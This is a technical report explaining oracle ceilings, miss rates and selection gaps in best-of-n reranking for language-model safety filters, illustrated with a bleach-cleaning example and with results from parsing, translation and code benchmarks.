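# Oracle ceilings in best-of-n reranking for output safety filters

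## How best-of-n selection works and why the sample limits it

At each step, a language model gives every possible next word or word fragment a probability and draws one according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. Best-of-n selection uses this variation by drawing n responses to one prompt, scoring them with a second model, and showing the user only the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't need retraining, and the n responses can be generated in parallel. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes best-of-n as a widely used way to bring a model's output closer to what people want.

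In best-of-n selection for safety, a language model called the generator writes n responses, which form the candidate list. A safety filter accepts or rejects each candidate. A ranking model, usually a reward model that developers train on human preferences to predict how much people would like a response, then orders the accepted candidates. The top candidate becomes the returned response. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) formalize this pipeline in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* as a procedure that drops every candidate whose predicted safety falls below a threshold, returns the remaining candidate with the highest predicted reward, and abstains (returns nothing) if none remain. The filter and the ranking model together form a reranker, which is any procedure that picks one candidate from an existing list without writing new ones.

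Commercial safety filters already work on outputs in roughly this way, though usually on one response at a time. Google's *Safety and content filters*, the documentation for its Gemini models, describes a filter that covers hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. The filter gives each category separate scores for the probability and severity of harm, and the customer sets the blocking threshold. A blocked response comes back empty, and the model gets no feedback. Because the filter can only block responses, a good answer has to come from the generator.

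### A question about bleach

Suppose a user asks what to mix with bleach to get a bathroom cleaner, and the system draws four candidates:

- "Add a cup of white vinegar, which also dissolves limescale."
- "Nothing except water. Dilute the bleach, open a window, and rinse well before you use any other product."
- "Never use ammonia. A little lemon juice is fine and improves the smell."
- "I can't help with questions about chemicals."

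The State of New Jersey's *Mixing Bleach with Other Cleaning Products Can Be Deadly*, a hazard alert for workers, warns that vinegar and lemon juice can both release chlorine gas from bleach. It describes a restaurant employee who died after bleach mixed with an acidic descaler inside a dishwasher. The vinegar and lemon-juice answers are unsafe. The refusal is safe but doesn't help the user. Only the water answer is an acceptable response, which here means one that is truly safe and useful enough to return.

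Suppose the filter rejects the vinegar answer but accepts the lemon-juice answer, perhaps because it opens with a correct warning about ammonia. This false acceptance does no harm if the ranking model ranks the water answer first. If it ranks the lemon-juice answer first, the user gets dangerous advice even though a good answer was in the list, and a better judge would have prevented it. If the water answer were not in the list, the best any judge could do would be to return the refusal, and no improvement to the filter or the ranking model would help this user clean the bathroom.

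### The oracle score and the ceiling

Write s(y) for the true score of a response y. It can be a grade on a scale, or simply 1 for an acceptable response and 0 for any other. For a candidate list y₁, …, yₙ, the oracle score is the largest of s(y₁), …, s(yₙ), which is what a perfect judge (an "oracle") would get by always picking the best candidate. It is also an upper limit on every reranker that uses the same list. The proof takes two lines:

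1. The returned response ŷ is one of y₁, …, yₙ.
2. Therefore s(ŷ) ≤ max{s(y₁), …, s(yₙ)}.

The inequality holds for each prompt, so it also holds for averages over prompts. In *LLM-as-an-Improver*, Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026) give the version for answers that are either right or wrong, and note that it doesn't require the candidates to be independent. They also point out that raising the ceiling requires new candidates, since a stronger judge can only get closer to it.

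The limit on best-of-n selection, the oracle score, does not depend on how the judge works. It is the same whether the judge is a list of banned words, a panel of experts or a random choice, and whether it checks each sentence separately or the whole response at once. Giving a judge more to read often improves its choices, but it does not raise the limit. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks scored by hidden tests. With the set of candidate patches held fixed, giving the judge access to the surrounding code repository raised the share of solved tasks from 67.0% to 69.6%, while the oracle score stayed at 79.2%.

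The proof does require that the system return one of the listed candidates. If a system edits the winning candidate, or writes a new one using the judge's feedback, its output was not in the original list, so that list's ceiling no longer applies. Hu (2026) makes the same distinction in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, where selection can only capture an improvement that is already among the candidates, whereas repair can create one.

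Computing an oracle score requires the true label of every candidate, so researchers can only measure it afterwards, and no one could deploy it as a system. Hidden tests supply these labels for code, but safety labels come from people or another model, and these labelers disagree. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sampled responses to 876 harmful prompts from four fairly small models and had language models label each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Two labeling models agreed on 89.1% of the responses that both had labeled.

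Labeling errors do not cancel out in an oracle score, because the score takes the maximum over the list, and a single unacceptable response marked acceptable can raise it. Suppose the labeler wrongly marks 2% of unacceptable responses as acceptable, independently each time. A list of 16 unacceptable responses then has a 1 − 0.98^16 chance, about 28%, of appearing to contain an acceptable one. A published ceiling for a safety task may well be too high for this reason alone.

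### How often the list holds nothing acceptable

The miss rate is the share of prompts whose candidate list contains no acceptable response. When the true score can only be 1 or 0, the miss rate equals one minus the average oracle score.

For a single prompt it follows from one number. Let p be the probability that one draw from the generator gives an acceptable response. One draw fails with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all n of them fail with probability

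(1 − p)^n.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derive the success rate for n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, 1 − (1 − p)^n. They confirmed on math problems and on attempts to break models' safeguards that the failure rate on any one problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts. This formula assumes that attempts are independent, which the proof of the ceiling does not require. Separate random draws from a fixed model on a fixed prompt are independent, but candidates that a search procedure builds from one another are not.

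Over many prompts, the miss rate is the average of (1 − p)^n, computed with each prompt's own p. Averaging p first and putting the result into the formula can produce a very large error. Suppose 90% of prompts have p = 0.5, the other 10% have p = 0.01, and we draw n = 16 candidates for each.

- A prompt with p = 0.5 comes up empty with probability 0.5^16, or about 0.0015%.
- A prompt with p = 0.01 comes up empty with probability 0.99^16, or about 85%.
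- The miss rate is 0.9 × 0.000015 + 0.1 × 0.851, or about 8.5%.

The average p in this population is 0.451, and (1 − 0.451)^16 is about 0.007%, which is too low by a factor of more than a thousand. The curve (1 − p)^n bends upward, so its average over prompts is never lower than its value at the average p (Jensen's inequality). Any error from using the average p is therefore optimistic.

Nearly all the misses in the example come from the hardest tenth of prompts, and extra sampling reduces those misses slowly. Going from 16 candidates to 32 doubles the compute but lowers the overall miss rate only from 8.5% to 7.2%. Lowering the miss rate on the hard prompts to 5% would take about 300 candidates per prompt. If p is exactly zero for a prompt (a blind spot), no number of candidates would be enough.

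Real evaluations often report only the mean pass rate. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) warn in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the mean does not show how success varies across tasks. Their example is a system that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for a mean of 35%. If every task had a 35% success rate, five attempts at a task would all fail about 12% of the time. For the system in their example, all five fail about 25% of the time, averaged across its tasks.

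The obvious remedy is to measure p separately for each prompt, but this is hard when p is small. With 20 test draws, a prompt with p = 0.01 will show no successes about 82% of the time, and the evaluator then can't distinguish it from a prompt on which the model never succeeds.

How much p varies in safety work is partly unsettled, but Larsen's data make a single value for all prompts look implausible. Across 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (the setting that controls how random the draws are), between 18% and 28% of the harmful prompts, depending on the model, got more than one kind of response. The rest got the same kind every time, mostly refusals. Larsen counted a prompt as unstable when fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared a label. Instability varied by topic, affecting 89% of the requests for copyrighted text and none of the requests about self-harm. Some of this is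 labeling noise, and a refusal label is not the same as acceptability. Still, an average p is misleading for a generator whose responses are nearly fixed on most prompts and close to evenly split on others.

### Misses and the selection gap

When a system fails to return an acceptable response, either the list did not contain one or the reranker passed over it. With scores of 1 and 0, the two causes add up exactly:

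failure rate = miss rate + selection gap,

where the selection gap is the oracle score minus the score that the actual reranker achieves.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues report results for OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 nano on SWE-bench Verified. One attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks. With eight attempts per task, at least one was correct on 79.0%, and their reranker returned a correct one on 76.4%. Of the 23.6% that still failed, 21.0 points (89% of failures) were misses, where no attempt was correct, and 2.6 points (11%) were selection errors, which a perfect judge would have avoided.

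The balance can be quite different with a weaker judge. Hu gave several rerankers the same lists of five programs for problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and counted how often each reranker replaced an incorrect first sample with a correct one and how often it did the reverse.

| How the program was chosen | Solved | Rescued | Spoiled | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample, no choice | 72.33% | – | – | 11.74 points |
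| A different language model as judge | 74.31% | 175 | 118 | 9.76 points |
| Tests that a model wrote | 75.03% | 80 | 2 | 9.04 points |
| A language model of the same family as judge | 75.83% | 199 | 98 | 8.24 points |
| The problem's public tests | 80.47% | 235 | 0 | 3.60 points |
| Oracle | 84.07% | 339 | 0 | 0 |

The miss rate is 15.93% in every row because the lists never change. The column of spoiled answers shows why a reranker can gain little even when the ceiling leaves plenty of room for improvement. The same-family judge made well over half of the possible rescues, but lost half of that gain by discarding programs that already worked.

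Fixing a selection gap calls for a better judge, or better evidence for the existing one, such as tests it can run. Fixing a miss calls for changing the list of candidates through more samples, more varied samples, a stronger generator, or some way to write a new answer. Improving the judge does nothing for a miss, but adding samples can widen the selection gap, because a longer list gives a weak judge more chances to choose wrongly.

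### When the judge is a safety filter

Most of these figures come from tasks with a right answer. Safety changes what one should count.

The best candidate matters less, for a start. If the aim is the highest possible reward, the ceiling keeps rising with n, but at a crawl. *From Curiosity to Caution*, which studies best-of-n under imperfect reward models, works this out for rewards that follow a bell curve: *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that the best of N draws lies on average no more than √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. That is 2.4 standard deviations for 16 draws and 3.3 for 256. A safety filter has an easier job, because it needs only one candidate that is good enough. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) makes the case for treating harmlessness as a threshold to meet while the system maximizes something else, such as helpfulness. In its supporting experiment,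 GPT-4 judged over 90% of responses harmless once their harmlessness score passed −12, on a scale that ran from −36 to 0. For a threshold like this, p is the chance that one draw clears it, and the miss-rate formula applies directly. (The remaining few percent are false acceptances.)

The threshold can't be about safety alone, though, because a system can add a stock refusal to every list, and an oracle that looks only for safe responses will then score close to 100% on any prompt. Benchmarks can have the same property. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, counts empty responses as safe refusals. That is reasonable for measuring harm, but a model that printed nothing would get a perfect safe-response rate. In the two-group example, if a refusal does not count as acceptable, adding one to every list reduces the miss rate for "safe" to zero but leaves the miss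 rate for "acceptable" at 8.5%. The ceiling therefore mainly limits how often the system can return an answer that is both safe and useful.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, makes the same distinction in its training reward, which multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer gets zero however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one gets very little. The product is a sensible training signal but a slightly awkward definition of an acceptable answer, since a fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.5 gets the same reward as a fully safe one with a helpfulness score of 0.5. For a filter, it makes more sense to require a minimum score for each.

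Sometimes a refusal is the acceptable response. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) calls for full help when the intent behind a request is benign, limited or reframed help when the request has both harmless and harmful uses, and refusal or redirection when the intent is malicious. Yuan and colleagues likewise give credit for a refusal that explains itself and offers an alternative. On plainly malicious prompts, p is therefore probably close to 1 for most current models, and the ceiling hardly matters. The ceiling is a concern for prompts like the bleach question, where a good answer exists but the generator tends to produce either a hazardous answer or a brush-off.

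An oracle score also depends only on the best candidate, so it doesn't reflect how many of the others are dangerous. If fifteen of sixteen candidates are dangerous, a perfect judge still picks the good one, but a fallible judge has fifteen chances to accept a dangerous one. Some safety metrics therefore depend on the worst candidate instead. *SafeChain* (2025), a study of models that reason at length before answering, uses a measure that equals 1 only if all K sampled responses are safe, and contrasts it with the usual coding measure, which requires only one success. If each response is safe with probability 0.99, independently of the others, all 16 responses in a list are safe only about 85% of the time.

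An unsafe candidate reaches the user only if it passes the filter and outranks the safe ones. Wachi and colleagues quantify how this risk grows with the number of candidates. Suppose 1% of draws are unsafe, pass the filter, and score higher with the ranking model than any safe response the generator could produce. The system then returns an unsafe response at least 63% of the time with 100 candidates, and at least 99% of the time with 500. Adding candidates may therefore make the returned response worse, even though it never lowers the oracle score.

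Because only one acceptable response is needed, a system with a perfect judge could keep lists short by stopping at the first acceptable candidate. This would take 1/p draws on average, which is two for the easy prompts in the two-group example and a hundred for the hard ones. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) describes a practical version that draws candidates in small batches and stops once the best so far clears a threshold. In its safety setting, it adjusts that threshold as the total number of samples grows, so that the risk of a false acceptance stays constant.

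## Parsing: the correct tree missing from the list, and forests that hold more trees

Parsing researchers were measuring oracle scores in the 1990s, long before best-of-n sampling was used with chat models. A parser takes a sentence and returns a tree that groups its words into labelled phrases, and most sentences allow more than one tree. *Forest Reranking* (Huang, 2008) gives the example "I saw him with a mirror", where "with a mirror" can attach to the verb, meaning the mirror was the means of seeing, or to "him", meaning he was holding it.

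The usual test material is the Penn Treebank, a collection of Wall Street Journal sentences with hand-made reference trees. Researchers compare a parser's tree with the reference phrase by phrase, and a phrase is correct if the reference has a phrase with the same label over the same words. Precision is the share of the parser's phrases that are correct. Recall is the share of the reference phrases that the parser found. The F-score is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

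F = 2 × (matching phrases) / (phrases in the parser's tree + phrases in the reference tree).

If the mirror was the means of seeing, the reference tree has six phrases: the whole sentence, "I", "saw him with a mirror", "him", "with a mirror" and "a mirror". A parser that attaches the mirror to "him" finds all six and adds a seventh, "him with a mirror". Its precision is 6/7, its recall is 6/6, and its F-score is 12/13, or 92%. Because a parser can get the meaning of a sentence wrong and still score above 90%, the oracle F-scores below are much higher than the percentage of fully correct trees would be.

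### A "perfect" reranker in 1997

*A Linear Observed Time Statistical Parser Based on Maximum Entropy Models* (Ratnaparkhi, 1997) describes a parser that builds a tree through a long series of small decisions, each with an estimated probability. At each step it extends at most the 20 most probable partial trees, and it stops once it has 20 complete ones. Its top-ranked trees reached roughly 87% precision and 86% recall on the 2,416 sentences of the Treebank's section 23, the standard test set.

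Ratnaparkhi then considered a "perfect" reranking scheme that always picks the tree with the highest average of precision and recall from the 20, and noted that its performance is an upper bound for any real reranker of the same trees. This report calls that bound the oracle score. Precision and recall were both about 93% under this scheme, which Ratnaparkhi took as a good reason to work on reranking.

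In the same experiment, the parser's first choice matched the reference tree exactly for about 30% of the sentences, and the perfect scheme's choice did so for about 53%. The fully correct tree was therefore missing from the list for about 47% of sentences, even though the lists' oracle precision and recall were 93%. Exact match is the closer analogy for a safety filter, because a cleaning recipe whose only error is the lemon juice still fails.

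### How often the correct tree was missing

Huang gives a similar figure for a later system, in which 41% of the correct trees were missing from lists of roughly 30 candidates. Huang attributes the figure to Michael Collins's 2000 paper on reranking, but does not explain how Collins counted a match or which sentences he used. If the figure refers to exact matches, it is consistent with Ratnaparkhi's 47% for lists of 20, though the two parsers were different.

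*Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing*, Collins and Koo's 2005 journal version of that work, describes where such lists came from. Parsers normally save time through dynamic programming: when two partial analyses are interchangeable for the rest of the sentence, the parser keeps the more probable one and discards the other. This finds the single best tree efficiently but loses the runners-up. Collins and Koo turned off dynamic programming, limited the search in a cruder way, and kept every complete tree that survived. Their 36,000 training sentences had an average of 27 trees each, though the number varied a good deal. For some sentences in another part of the Treebank, Collins's parser listed only one tree.

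Collins and Koo acknowledge that the correct tree is sometimes missing from the list, but argue that this need not matter much. If the application gives credit for partial matches, the reranker has "head room" as long as the list contains a tree clearly better than the parser's first choice. That is a fair defence for parsing, but it doesn't apply to a task where a candidate either passes or fails.

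According to Huang, the correct tree can be missing from the list for two reasons. The search may have discarded it, in which case a longer list or a search that prunes less could recover it. Or the grammar may be unable to produce it, in which case the parser cannot get the sentence right however long the list is.

Charniak and Johnson (2005), in *Coarse-to-fine n-best parsing and MaxEnt discriminative reranking*, built better lists without giving up dynamic programming. Their parser first analyses the sentence with a crude grammar and deletes the phrases that look improbable. It then scores what is left with a much more detailed model, keeping the 50 best analyses of each phrase in each context instead of only one. The oracle F-score on section 23 rose with the length of the list as follows:

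| Trees in the list | 1 | 2 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle F-score | 89.7 | 91.4 | 94.8 | 96.0 | 96.8 |

The 50 trees are the parser's most probable trees in order, and running it again would give the same ones. Because they are not random draws, the formula (1 − p)^n does not describe this curve.

The quality of a list depends on more than its length. Charniak and Johnson compare their parser with an earlier one by Brian Roark, which returned about 70 trees per sentence but had an oracle score of only 94.1. Their reranker scored 90.4 when trained on Collins's lists and 91.0 when trained on their own.

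The reranker's 91.0 was still far below the oracle's 96.8, even though the reranker could use information from the whole tree. Because it had only 50 trees per sentence to score, Charniak and Johnson could let its features (the measured properties that raise or lower a tree's score) be "essentially arbitrary functions" of the tree. They used more than a million features. Some measured whether the phrases on either side of an "and" had parallel structure several levels down, and others followed the right-hand edge of the tree from top to bottom. In 2005, then, a reranker that could assess the whole output recovered less than a fifth of the gap between the parser's first choice and the oracle.

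Part of an oracle score of 97 or 98 may come from candidates that happen to reproduce annotators' mistakes, because the oracle picks the tree closest to the reference, even where the reference is wrong. Charniak and Johnson remark that human annotators surely agree with one another well under 100% of the time, and they suggest 97% as a reasonable guess at the upper limit on the Treebank's accuracy.

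### Fifty trees, five or six choices

Huang objects that the trees in an n-best list are nearly all alike. Five independent two-way ambiguities produce 2⁵ = 32 trees and six produce 2⁶ = 64, so a list of 50 typically covers the combinations of only five or six ambiguities. The rest of the structure is the same in every candidate, and the list stores it repeatedly. The problem is worst for long sentences, since the number of possible trees usually grows exponentially with length. A sentence with 20 such ambiguities would have just over a million trees, and a list of 50 would hold about 0.005% of them.

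A packed forest avoids the repetition by storing each part once. Its nodes are labelled stretches of the sentence, such as "verb phrase, words 2 to 6". Each node has one or more hyperedges, each of which records one way to build the node from smaller ones. In the mirror sentence, the verb phrase "saw him with a mirror" has two hyperedges. One joins "saw", "him" and "with a mirror", and the other joins "saw" to the single phrase "him with a mirror". Both rely on the same node for "with a mirror". A tree is extracted by starting at the top and choosing one hyperedge at every node reached. With twenty independent two-way ambiguities, a forest needs only 40 alternatives to represent the full million trees.

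Charniak's parser already builds something close to a forest internally, and Huang modified it to output one. The raw forests were huge, so Huang pruned them. For each hyperedge, the pruning algorithm finds the most probable tree that uses it, and removes the hyperedge if that tree is much less probable than the best tree overall. In the main experiments, the cutoff was a difference of more than 10 in log probability. The pruned forests averaged 123 hyperedges per sentence, about an eighth of the size of a 50-best list.

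This rule keeps trees that a list would leave out, because a tree survives if each of its parts belongs to some good tree, even when the combination is improbable. The correct tree might combine the third-best analysis of a sentence's opening clause with the fourth-best analysis of its ending. That combination could rank far down among complete trees, but the forest includes it as long as both pieces are in the forest.

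### Local and non-local features

Nobody can score a million trees one at a time, so a forest reranker has to work on the parts. Whether it can do so exactly depends on the feature. Huang calls a feature f local if its value on a tree y is the sum of its values on the hyperedges e that make up the tree:

f(y) = Σ f(e), summed over every e in y.

Any feature that cannot be split up this way is non-local. For example, the number of verb phrases made up of a verb, a noun phrase and a prepositional phrase is a local feature, because a single hyperedge contains the whole pattern, but the number of those directly under a sentence node is non-local, because the sentence node belongs to a different hyperedge.

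As that example shows, a non-local feature can involve parts of the tree that are close together. A feature can also cover a wide area and still be local. One of Huang's features, for example, classifies a phrase by its label, its length and the words on either side of it. It is local because the words are part of the input and are the same in every candidate. If it used the grammatical categories of those neighbouring words instead, it would be non-local, because the parser assigns the categories and they may differ between trees.

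The same distinction applies to checks on a chat model's answer. Counting banned words is a local check, because the total is the sum of the counts for each sentence. Checking whether an answer recommends bleach in one paragraph and vinegar in another is non-local, since each paragraph may be harmless alone.

With only local features, dynamic programming finds the best tree in the forest exactly. It works upwards from the words and keeps only the best way of building each node. Discarding the alternatives is safe because nothing higher in the tree changes their scores relative to the winner's. With a non-local feature, a verb phrase that came second may overtake the winner once the nodes above it are added, but the algorithm has already discarded it.

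### Scoring non-local features inside the forest

Huang computes each non-local feature as early as possible. The feature that depends on the node above a verb phrase can be computed as soon as the sentence node forms. A feature based on the smallest piece of tree joining two neighbouring words can be computed at the first node that covers both. Each node therefore adds the part of each feature that could not be computed in any of its smaller subtrees. A few features, such as the length of the path down the right-hand edge, can only be computed at the root.

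Since a runner-up may still win, the algorithm keeps up to k subtrees at each node (k was 15) instead of one. It fills these places by a method called cube pruning, which Huang took over from machine translation:

1. For each hyperedge, combine the best available subtrees of its children, and score the result with both local and newly computable non-local features.
2. Put these combinations in a queue and take out the best.
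3. Score its neighbours, which swap one child's subtree for that child's next best, and add them to the queue.
4. Repeat until k combinations are out or the queue is empty, then sort them.

The slides from Huang's conference talk include a small example with costs, where lower is better. One child has three subtrees with costs of 1.0, 1.1 and 3.5, and the other has three with costs of 1.0, 3.0 and 8.0, which makes nine combinations. The lowest pair adds up to 2.0, and its non-local features raise that to 2.5. The search takes this pair out and scores its two neighbours at 2.4 and 9.0. It takes out the 2.4, scores two more neighbours at 5.1 and 9.5, and takes out the 5.1. It has now scored five of the nine combinations and found the three with the lowest costs. The final sort is necessary because the 2.4 came out after the 2.5.

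Cube pruning is approximate. A good combination with low-scoring neighbours can go unscored, and a subtree that ranks sixteenth at its node is dropped even if the best complete tree contains it. Unlike a list reranker, which scores every candidate on its list, a forest reranker builds only a small part of its forest.

### Finding the best tree in a forest

The oracle score of a list is easy to find by scoring every tree. Finding it for a forest is harder, even when the reference tree is known, because the F-score is a ratio, so the tree with the best F-score need not consist of the subtrees with the best F-scores.

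Huang avoids this problem by postponing the division, since counts can be added across subtrees and ratios can't. For each node, the algorithm keeps a table that lists, for every possible subtree size t, the largest number of the t phrases that could match the reference. Suppose one child can match 1 phrase with a subtree of 2, or 2 with a subtree of 3, and the other can match 4 with a subtree of either 4 or 5. Together they can match 5 out of 6, 6 out of 7, or 6 out of 8. The parent node is itself a phrase, so every size goes up by one, and every match count does too if the reference contains the parent. When a node has several hyperedges, the algorithm keeps the highest count for each size.

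The algorithm computes F-scores only at the root. If the parent in this example were the root and one of 8 phrases in the reference, the options would be 6 matches out of 7 phrases, 7 out of 8, and 7 out of 9. Their F-scores are 80%, 87.5% and 82%, so the oracle tree has 8 phrases. Finding the oracle tree took about 0.05 seconds per sentence on the pruned forests.

Huang needed the oracle trees for training as well as measurement. The training method, a perceptron, compares the tree the reranker picked with a target tree and shifts the feature weights towards the target. If the target were the reference tree and the forest did not contain it, the weights would keep moving even after the reranker had picked the best tree available. Huang therefore used the oracle tree as the target.

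### What the forest changed

Huang compared both methods on section 23, where the parser's top-ranked tree had an F-score of 89.72. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between that score and the oracle score the full reranker closed.

| Candidates | Oracle | Local features only | All features | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-best list | 96.7 | 91.28 | 91.43 | 24% |
| 100-best list | 97.2 | – | 91.49 | 24% |
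| Packed forest | 97.8 | 91.25 | 91.69 | 24% |

The forest raised the ceiling because it held more trees, and with looser pruning its oracle score rose further, to 98.6. Non-local features don't explain the higher ceiling, since the list rerankers used the same features and stayed below the ceilings of their lists.

How much the reranker gained from the extra trees depended on its features. With local features alone, the forest scored no better than the list despite its higher ceiling (91.25 against the list's 91.28). Adding non-local features raised the list's score by 0.15 points and the forest's by 0.44. A plausible explanation is that the extra trees differ from those on the list mostly in how their parts fit together, which local features can't detect. The differences are small, though, and Huang suspects that unstable training inflated the list's score with local features.

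The forest reranker's overall score of 91.69 is five points below the 50-best oracle, so a better reranker could in principle have matched it using only the original 50 trees. The forest may still have made a difference for individual sentences, because it let the reranker return a tree that was not among the 50. When all 50 were flawed, this was the only way to get the sentence right. Huang does not report how often this happened.

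The selection gap, meanwhile, grew from 5.3 points to 6.1. Part of that gap now arises because cube pruning may fail to build the best tree, a problem that list reranking doesn't have and that a better scoring model alone would not fix.

The forest still improved the F-score more than a longer list did. Doubling the list from 50 to 100 trees raised the score by 0.06 points, and extracting the features took 44 hours of computing. The forest raised it by 0.26 points over the 50-best list, with under three hours of feature extraction but much slower training. On two processors, either approach took about a day in total.

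A chat model has no direct counterpart to a parse forest. A forest can share a phrase between trees only because the phrase's score does not depend on everything around it. Charniak and Johnson point out that each extra piece of context in a parser's probability model splits parts that could otherwise be shared, so dynamic programming requires more computation. A language model conditions every word on all the words before it, so two answers with different openings cannot share a stored continuation and its probability. Huang's method of scoring unfinished pieces does carry over, as partial safety checks on unfinished text.

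### When the ceiling itself is hard to compute

Translation systems of the same era kept their candidates in lattices, graphs where each path from start to finish spells out one translation. A forest generalizes a lattice from sequences to trees. In *Computing Lattice BLEU Oracle Scores for Machine Translation*, Sokolov, Wisniewski and Yvon looked for the path with the best score under BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human reference.

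BLEU credits a word at most as many times as the reference contains it, so the value of one step along a path depends on the other steps. This makes finding the best path exactly NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every lattice. Sokolov and colleagues compared several approximations. Each returns a real path through the lattice, so its score can fall below the true ceiling but never exceed it. Labelling errors bias the estimate in the opposite direction.

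Their measurements also confirm how little a list covers. For French to English, one system's own choices scored 27.88 BLEU, and the best translations in its 100-best lists scored 36.36. The lists had to grow to 10,000 translations each before their oracle matched even a crude lattice oracle that counted only single matching words.

### The best and the worst candidate

An oracle score shows how much a reranker could gain, and the score from always picking the worst candidate shows how much it could lose. Yang, Zhang and Dong (2017), in *Neural Reranking for Named Entity Recognition*, measured both for a program that marks the names of people, organizations and places in news text. The program's first choices had an F-score of 88.15. With ten candidates per sentence, always choosing the best would give 97.13, and always choosing the worst would give 39.08.

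The possible loss is more than five times the possible gain, and both grow with the length of the list. Yang and colleagues therefore describe reranking with a larger n as potentially more rewarding but also more difficult. Their reranker replaces each marked name with its type, producing a pattern such as "PER was born in LOC", and a neural network scores the whole pattern. This non-local check is sensible, since a sentence is unlikely to begin with "LOC was born in". The reranker reached 89.25, achieving about an eighth of the available gain. The final score also gave some weight to the original program's probability for each candidate, which probably helped keep the reranker from choosing candidates near the bottom of the list.

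### A stronger generator, and a list that protects the judge

The most direct way to raise the ceiling is to start from a better generator. Fried, Stern and Klein (2017), in *Improving Neural Parsing by Disentangling Model Combination and Reranking Effects*, took candidates from a neural parser that kept 100 partial trees during its search and found an oracle F-score of 98.2, compared with 95.9 for the 50-best lists from Charniak's parser. They appear to have measured both on development data, so the second figure differs a little from those above. The longer list probably explains only a small part of the difference, since going from 50 to 100 trees added half a point in Huang's experiments.

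The better candidates also led to better choices. Fried and colleagues reranked both sets with the same neural language model, which treats a parse tree as a string of symbols. Its selections scored 92.79 from Charniak's lists and 93.66 from the new ones, a gain of about 0.9 points, while the ceiling rose by 2.3 points.

They then used the scoring model itself to search for trees that it rated highly, and added these to the list. Adding trees cannot lower the ceiling, but the results got worse. With the language model as the scorer, the F-score fell from 93.66 to 93.47. With a second scoring model, a neural grammar, it fell from 93.45 to 92.78. Both drops were statistically significant. The scoring models gave high probabilities to some poor trees, which did not affect the results as long as the original parser left those trees off the list. When the neural grammar scored only trees from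 its own search, the F-score was 89.55, compared with 92.22 for the parser that had supplied the original lists.

A short list from a good generator limits a reranker but also protects it, because the generator has already rejected most bad candidates, including some that the reranker would have wrongly chosen. Wachi and colleagues' calculation for safety filters has the same structure.

Fried and colleagues found a simple fix, which was to score each tree with a weighted average of the two models' log probabilities. With the neural grammar as the second model, the combined score reached 93.87 on the original list and 93.92 after they added the extra trees. A poor tree now had to score well under both models to be chosen, and the larger list helped very slightly.

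## Code, translation and reasoning: how the miss rate falls with more samples

Unlike the parsers, a language model can keep generating new candidates until the budget runs out. It therefore matters in practice how fast the miss rate falls as n grows, and how much of that improvement remains when the judge is imperfect.

Farinhas, Li and Martins gave the first formulas of this kind, which they called reranking laws, in *Reranking Laws for Language Generation* (2024). The formulas draw on communication theory, where a sender repeats a message to get it through a noisy channel. The generator is the sender, the n candidates are the copies (some corrupted), and the reranker is the receiver. Any acceptable answer will do, so the reranker doesn't have to recover one particular message.

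### A formula for an imperfect reranker

Let e be the chance that one candidate is unacceptable, so e = 1 − p. With n independent draws, a perfect reranker fails with probability e^n, while one that picks at random fails with probability e for any n.

For the cases in between, Farinhas and colleagues use the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings. An order's probability falls by a factor of q for each swap of neighbours needed to reach it from the true order, which lists the candidates from best to worst. A q of 0 gives a perfect reranker and a q of 1 a random one. Best-of-n uses only the top-ranked candidate, and the chance that this is truly the j-th best is proportional to q^(j−1). With q = 0.5 and a long list, the reranker picks the best candidate half the time, the second best a quarter of the time, and so on.

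The failure rate follows in three steps:

1. Suppose A of the n candidates are acceptable. They fill the top A places in the true order, so the reranker fails if it picks from place A + 1 or below. The chance of that is (q^A − q^n) / (1 − q^n).
2. A varies from list to list. For independent draws, the average of q^A is [q(1 − e) + e]^n.
3. The failure rate is therefore ([q(1 − e) + e]^n − q^n) / (1 − q^n).

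If the generator fails 30% of the time (e = 0.3), with q = 0.5 and n = 16, the bracket is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.65 and the failure rate is about 0.1%. A perfect reranker would fail about 4 times in a billion. On long lists, the imperfect reranker does as well as a perfect one would with a generator that fails 65% of the time. It rarely fails even though it misses the best candidate half the time, because about 11 of the 16 candidates are acceptable and the second or fifth best will usually do.

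### Better than random is not enough

A reranker can do better than chance and still never drive the error to zero. Farinhas and colleagues give the example of a reranker that picks the j-th best of n candidates with probability proportional to n − j + 1. On a list of 16, the best candidate gets a weight of 16 and the worst a weight of 1, but the failure rate never falls below e², however long the list is. The table uses e = 0.3.

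| Candidates | Perfect | Mallows, q = 0.5 | Weights n − j + 1 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 12.4% | 17.4% | 30% |
| 16 | 4 in a billion | 0.1% | 11.5% | 30% |
| 64 | practically 0 | 1 in a trillion | 9.6% | 30% |

On a long list, this reranker does about as well as a perfect judge who sees only two randomly drawn candidates, so its error levels off at e², or 9%. Raising the weights to the power r changes this limit to e^(r+1), the error of a perfect judge who sees r + 1 candidates.

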